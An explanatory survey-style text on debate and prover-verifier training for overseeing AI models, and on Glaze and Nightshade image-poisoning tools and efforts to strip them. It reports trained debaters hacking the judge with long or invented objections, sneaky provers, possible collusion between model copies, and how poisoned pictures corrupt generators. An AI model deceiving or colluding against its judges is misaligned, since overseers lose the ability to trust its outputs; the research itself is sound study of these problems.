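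The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, also published that year, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

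### Training the verifier as well

The judge stayed fixed in those experiments. A prover-verifier game also trains the judge, here called the verifier, which is possible only if somebody knows the right answers to the training problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model was the prover, and its instructions told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round had two stages:

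1. The small verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practises against this verifier. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in its sneaky role for incorrect ones.

If the verifier gives a correct solution a score of 0.3 and an incorrect one 0.9, the helpful prover still gets a higher reward for the correct solution, because the reward depends first on correctness and only then on the verifier's score. Without that rule, the prover could learn to write incorrect solutions that persuade the verifier.

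Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. The participants' accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions, although no human had taken part in the game, but fell on the sneaky prover's. Unlike the small verifier, they had not learned to resist the sneaky prover, so clearer writing protects people only if they know that the writer meant to help.

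A prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for clarity a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid it, in which one model solves the problem and another learns to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewriting seemed to make solutions clearer without making them less accurate, but the paper leaves careful tests with human readers to future work.

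### Persuasive lies and biased judges

One objection to debate is that rewarding models for convincing people may train them to deceive. Irving and colleagues reply that each debater has an opponent who gains by exposing deception, and that the rules force nobody to lie because debaters choose their own answers. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whoever rewards it. In the experiments with hidden stories, more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, which supports their argument.

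The 2026 training runs are less encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question, and this often fooled the judge. Letting Alice reply restored the solver's accuracy to nearly its level with the normal judge. However, Alice's replies were not good examples of honest argument either, because they relied on capital letters and accusations.

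People do not reliably resist falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models tried to change people's minds. Models arguing for a falsehood did relatively worse when the person was already confident of the truth. When people were unsure, truth and falsehood were equally persuasive. Debate is supposed to help these unsure judges, though it would also give them an opposing speaker.

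Judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the judge may never consider Bob's argument fairly. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, and Carro and colleagues later tried this. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had learned from the debate.

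Voting did not significantly help panels of model judges. Requiring the judges to agree made the results worse, because those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Copies of one model share errors, so a panel of them offers much less protection than its size suggests.

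### Errors that neither side can find

Even a perfect judge could not settle some debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater may build a long, complicated argument, called an obfuscated argument, to which the honest debater has no short reply. In the worst case, one step is wrong but neither debater can work out which. In the debate about primes, Bob might be sure that the total was wrong but have no practical way to tell which half contained the mistake. The rules require him to choose one, so Alice will often win.

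The liar does not need to know where the error is either, so reading Alice's thoughts would not help. More efficient debaters only partly help. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2023 protocol called doubly-efficient debate needs only polynomial computation from the honest side, even against a liar with exponentially more, but addressing obfuscated arguments took further work.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

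Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being right. Alice gains nothing on average by objecting that some step deserves more than 99%, because that step will be right 99 times in 100, as Bob estimated. But together the 100 estimates imply about one error, which is enough to reject an argument that needs every step. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, with limited computing power, can't distinguish them from the truth.

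This guarantee requires Bob to have about as much computing power as Alice. True answers must also have stable arguments, meaning that their conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their steps. If a true conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be almost certain, slight doubt about each step could undermine it, and an honest Alice might lose. As in other forms of debate, the judge must get the simplest claims right, and training must find strategies close to the best ones. The protocol removes the need to find an error that nobody can find, but it is only a partial answer to the problem because nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

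### If the debaters cooperate

Debate informs the judge only if the debaters really oppose each other. If they colluded, Alice could give a false answer and Bob could let it pass. The judge would then be worse off than with no debate, because the lack of objections would look like evidence that the answer was correct.

The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent the debaters from colluding. If a win is worth 1 point, their rewards always total 1 point, so Bob loses by keeping quiet about Alice's lie. Suppose a developer instead gave each debater 1 point whenever both seemed honest. The judge can't observe honesty directly, so Alice and Bob could earn 2 points between them by telling the same lie and never criticising each other. Irving and colleagues reject such a reward for this reason. They also warn that a capable debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides always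 win.

The same concern applies to the format that Elasky and colleagues used, in which both debaters can win. It did no harm there because nobody trained the models on the results, but if it were used in training, it could reward agreement more than criticism.

A zero-sum reward removes the incentive to collude, but the models still have to learn through training not to collude. The debaters are usually copies of one model. If that model already had some aim of its own, both copies might stay silent about a lie that served that aim, and the reward could correct them only if one copy sometimes pointed out the lie.

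Kenton and colleagues ran a mild version of this test in 2026, with the weakened judge. They told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to defend them and attack correct ones. Training largely overrode Alice's instructions, and the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate with that judge. But Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were less accurate. They did not test a model that had learned a habit of deception, which is probably harder to train away than an instruction.

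## Artists' tools that disrupt the training of image generators

Some artists now alter their own pictures so that image generators can't learn to copy them. Their methods are similar to those of spammers and jailbreakers, but their purpose is more sympathetic. In technical terms, the artist is the attacker and whoever trains the generator is the defender.

The best-known of these tools are Glaze and Nightshade, both free, from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago. In an early exchange at a meeting of artists, described in Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Zhao suggested tracking how much of each artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. The painter Karla Ortiz wanted something more fun, a tool that would make a generator produce bananas whenever someone put Ortiz's name in a prompt.

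### How Glaze misleads a copier

Glaze is a defence against style mimicry, in which someone downloads an artist's pictures and trains an existing image generator further on them. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report that 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor can be enough for this training. The copier can then generate pictures of anything in that artist's style. Artists could avoid this by not posting their work, but most find customers by posting it.

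Glaze targets the generator's feature extractor, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. It alters a picture x in three steps:

1. It picks a style clearly different from the artist's own, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting.
2. An existing model repaints x in that style, keeping the same subject and layout.
3. Glaze searches for a small change δ to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the repainted version.

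In symbols, the third step is

min over δ of distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(repainted x)), with the visible size of δ below a limit p

where Φ is the feature extractor. The artist posts x + δ and keeps the original.

The repainted version makes the search more efficient. Suppose the extractor describes a picture with two numbers, 2 for style and 7 for content, and the repainted version has 9 and 7. If the limit allows a straight-line shift of 3, all of it goes into style, which moves from 2 to 5. If Glaze instead targeted an unrelated picture with 9 and 0, the shift would be split equally between style and content, and style would move by only about 2.1.

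The result is a kind of adversarial example, since a barely visible, calculated change makes a network misjudge a picture. It is also a kind of poisoning, because the change harms a model only when someone trains it on the picture. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift in the picture's features helps. A small shift may not change a classifier's label, but a generator's output changes continuously, so someone copying the artist gets a blend of two styles that often looks wrong.

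### What artists thought of the results

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists and showed them original pictures alongside imitations. The table gives the share of ratings in which the artists called the protection "successful" or "very successful".

| Situation | Rated successful |
|---|---|
| No protection | 4.6% |
| Glaze at its standard strength | 93.3% |
| Glaze on only a quarter of the artist's pictures | 87.2% |
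| Glaze against a commercial imitation service | about 92% |
| Glaze against copiers who try to clean the pictures | at least 85.3% |

More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures altered at the standard strength. Nearly a third would accept four times that strength, at which the changes are clearly visible.

The artists' judgments of whether an imitation captured a style were more reliable than any automatic score. But the last row depends on which cleaning methods Glaze's own developers tried, and an imitation that was merely ugly also counted as a success for Glaze. Glaze can't protect pictures that copiers already have, or styles that generators learned in their original training, such as impressionism.

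In June 2025, TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* reported more than 8.8 million combined downloads of the tools, though that probably includes many people downloading updates. In November 2026 the Glaze Project was offering version 2.2. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that treating a single image can take hours, and called the visible changes a "necessary sacrifice".

### Nightshade and the poisoning of whole concepts

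Glaze protects one artist's style from people who copy it deliberately. Nightshade targets companies that collect pictures from the web to train general-purpose generators. A picture treated with Nightshade might look like a dog to a person and carry the caption "dog", but have features closer to those of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

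Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that although large generators train on billions of pictures, far fewer pictures relate to any one concept. This matters because earlier poisoning methods needed to control nearly 20% of the training data, which is impractical at that scale. Suppose a generator trains on a billion pictures, of which 2,000 have captions mentioning a particular rare animal. Adding 100 poisoned pictures of that animal changes a ten-millionth of the whole set, but almost 5% of the pictures from which the generator learns about the animal. Nightshade also increases each picture's effect by choosing changes that all push the generator in the same wrong direction.

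Shan and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in their tests, which included a study with 185 people. After they poisoned 250 concepts in one model, its pictures became worse in general, including for requests unrelated to those concepts.

Nightshade (2024) doesn't hide an artist's style, so its developers advise artists at risk of mimicry not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. Zakuga runs every picture through Nightshade and then Glaze.

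### The case for attacks

Two years before Glaze, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) argued in *Adversarial for Good?* that researchers were neglecting such tools. Machine learning tends to favour those with the most data and computing power, and people may have good reason to resist a system that watches them or decides whether they get a loan. Attacks let them do so from outside the system. For example, a person can alter photographs to defeat face recognition, or test whether a company trained a model on their data without consent. Albert and colleagues asked why researchers so rarely treat the model as the adversary.

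Albert and colleagues answered that the field's values are an obstacle. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the wider impact of their work. Albert and colleagues found 91 accepted papers on attacks and defences, excluding those on GANs as a different sense of "adversarial", and read the 88 impact statements that these papers included.

| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent | Unclear or not addressed |
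|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself, whatever the system is for | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

If every system should resist attack, so should a face-recognition system used against protesters. Few of the statements covered that case.

The numbers support the claim about attitudes better than the claim about their effects. About two-thirds of the statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, so some may reflect a hurried answer to a new requirement more than settled values. Nearly half expressed no view on whether attackers are bad. Albert and colleagues also didn't test whether researchers who hold these assumptions avoid protective projects. Such projects may be rare for other reasons, such as a lack of funding. A third of the 91 papers had military funding, but Albert and colleagues are careful not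 to say that this alone determines what people study.

Still, the argument shows a flaw in the field's language. "Attack" and "defence" describe who is trying to change a model's behaviour and who is trying to preserve it. Whether that behaviour deserves protection is a separate question, and many people would say it does not when the model was trained to imitate a living painter without permission.

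### Harm to other users

*Adversarial for Good?* hardly discusses bystanders. A later survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), adopts the same general idea but adds the condition that a protective attack must not introduce a new kind of harm to society.

Glaze comes fairly close to meeting it. The changes mainly affect people who train a generator on the artist's pictures, and in Shan and colleagues' experiments an automatic captioning program still described protected pictures correctly. Nightshade is harder to defend on this test. When 250 poisoned concepts make a whole generator worse, they affect not only someone copying Ortiz but also a teacher illustrating a worksheet, who did not choose the training data and probably cannot know what was in it.

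Nightshade's developers defend it as a deterrent. Artists can ask companies not to collect their work, but a company can ignore the request without consequence. If ignoring it might damage an expensive model, the company has a reason to respect it or pay for a licence. On this view, the company is responsible for the harm to users because it took the pictures against their owners' wishes. That seems reasonable when a company has ignored a clear refusal, but the argument is weaker when the company collected the picture in good faith, perhaps from a third party who had removed the artist's notice.

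Nothing in the mathematics of Nightshade restricts it to artists. A business could use it to spoil pictures of a rival's product, or a political group to corrupt what a generator draws for an opponent's name. Tools that defeat face recognition have the same problem, since an alteration that hides a protester could also help a fraudster past an identity check like ID.me's. No algorithm can limit these methods to good causes, so doing that would take rules about who may use them and for what purposes.

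### How easily the protection comes off

Strong evidence suggests that the tools don't work, which would make these worries less important. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They assumed that every picture available to the copier was protected, and used only standard image-processing tools that existed when the protections were released.

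Glaze became much weaker when Hönig and colleagues switched to a different common training program, without trying to get around it. With some effort to do so, they could make imitations from protected pictures that were as good as those made from unprotected ones. Paid online workers judged the imitations, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, since they are the ones who might buy an imitation.

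They consider the problem inherent because the artist has to move first. The artist can't change a picture's protection once someone has downloaded it, and the copier can wait for a better way to remove it. Moving second usually helps the attacker, as it did against the broken defences for image classifiers, but here it helps the copier, who is defending a model against the artist's changes to the picture.

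Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, went further by training a system to recognise the changes that protection tools make to pictures. Anyone can download these tools and run them on any picture, so the researchers could make as many training examples as they needed. LightShed correctly identified 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It could also remove the changes, and it worked on several tools, including Glaze. The Glaze Project doesn't publish Glaze's source code, to make such attacks harder, but LightShed needs only the pictures Glaze produces.

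Accurate detection of treated pictures can help or hurt artists. If a company uses it to leave those pictures out of its training data, Nightshade has deterred the company from using them, and the company's users are not harmed either. If the company cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway, Nightshade has failed to protect the artist. The company then risks little by using treated pictures, so artists again depend on its conscience or the law.

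Most of the people who break these tools say they are on the artists' side. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creative people need to know they are still at risk, and that researchers should work with them on better protection. Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their findings before publishing, as is standard in security research.

### Whether weak protection is better than none

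The Chicago team had already responded to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Their main objection was that IMPRESS had little effect for artists not famous enough for the generator to know their style already. Hönig and colleagues included contemporary artists partly to meet that objection.

The Glaze Project acknowledged in a note on the 2024 results that the new method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze, and it released version 2.1 to resist the method. According to the note, removing the protection often destroys part of the original picture. The damage is greatest in art with fine texture, so a copier learns a degraded style from it. Art with smooth, flat colours is easier to clean.

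The deeper disagreement is about whether an imperfect tool is useful. Hönig and colleagues fear that a false sense of security could lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept private. The Glaze Project compares its tools with spam filters and anti-virus programs, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and says artists understand that they will need to update their protection.

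The comparison with spam filters only partly holds. An updated filter checks every message that arrives afterwards, and a message that got through last year does little further harm. An artist can treat a picture again and replace it online, but cannot change the copies that other people have saved, and a style may stay valuable for decades. Many copiers, however, are casual users who won't bother to remove the protection. Glaze probably helps against them and does little against anyone determined. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on what the artist would do without it. Artists who would post their pictures anyway get some protection in exchange for some time and a little image quality. But Glaze could do real harm to artists who would otherwise have kept their pictures offline, if it persuades them to post work that determined copiers can then imitate.

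### Newer tools and the courts

Protection has become even easier to remove. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models removed it more effectively than methods designed for the purpose, in eight case studies covering six schemes. Improving image generators therefore also gives copiers better tools for removing protection.

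New protections are still appearing. *VETO* (2026) aims to protect pictures from editing by the most advanced AI models. The company Sanative AI offers a free service with a paid tier (*Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking*). Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, describes ShieldFont, a typeface that extends the idea to text.

In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks and found that the same treatment protected some far better than others. A picture that was hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Their tool, PATINA, runs one short trial on a picture, predicts how well each method would work at each strength, and picks the weakest treatment that should protect it.

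The target was the point where about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. On one measure of style, 17.8% of the artworks missed the target when all received the same treatment, compared with 3.8% when PATINA chose the treatment for each, with the same limit on the treatments' average visibility. If the copier cleans the pictures thoroughly first, no treatment protects many of them, but PATINA can warn the artist before a picture goes online.

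*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes another approach, which controls style inside the generator as it makes a picture and leaves the artist's own pictures unaltered. This avoids the problem of moving first, since the control can change at any time. But whoever runs the generator has to install it, and a copier running an open model at home is unlikely to do so.

The law may eventually matter more than any of these tools, and Glaze's developers have always described Glaze as a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up. Ortiz and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. But copyright may not cover the harm Glaze was built to prevent. According to the LightShed project's website, copyright protects a particular expression, not a style. An artist might therefore win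 a case about copying pictures for training and still have no claim against a new picture that merely looks like their work.
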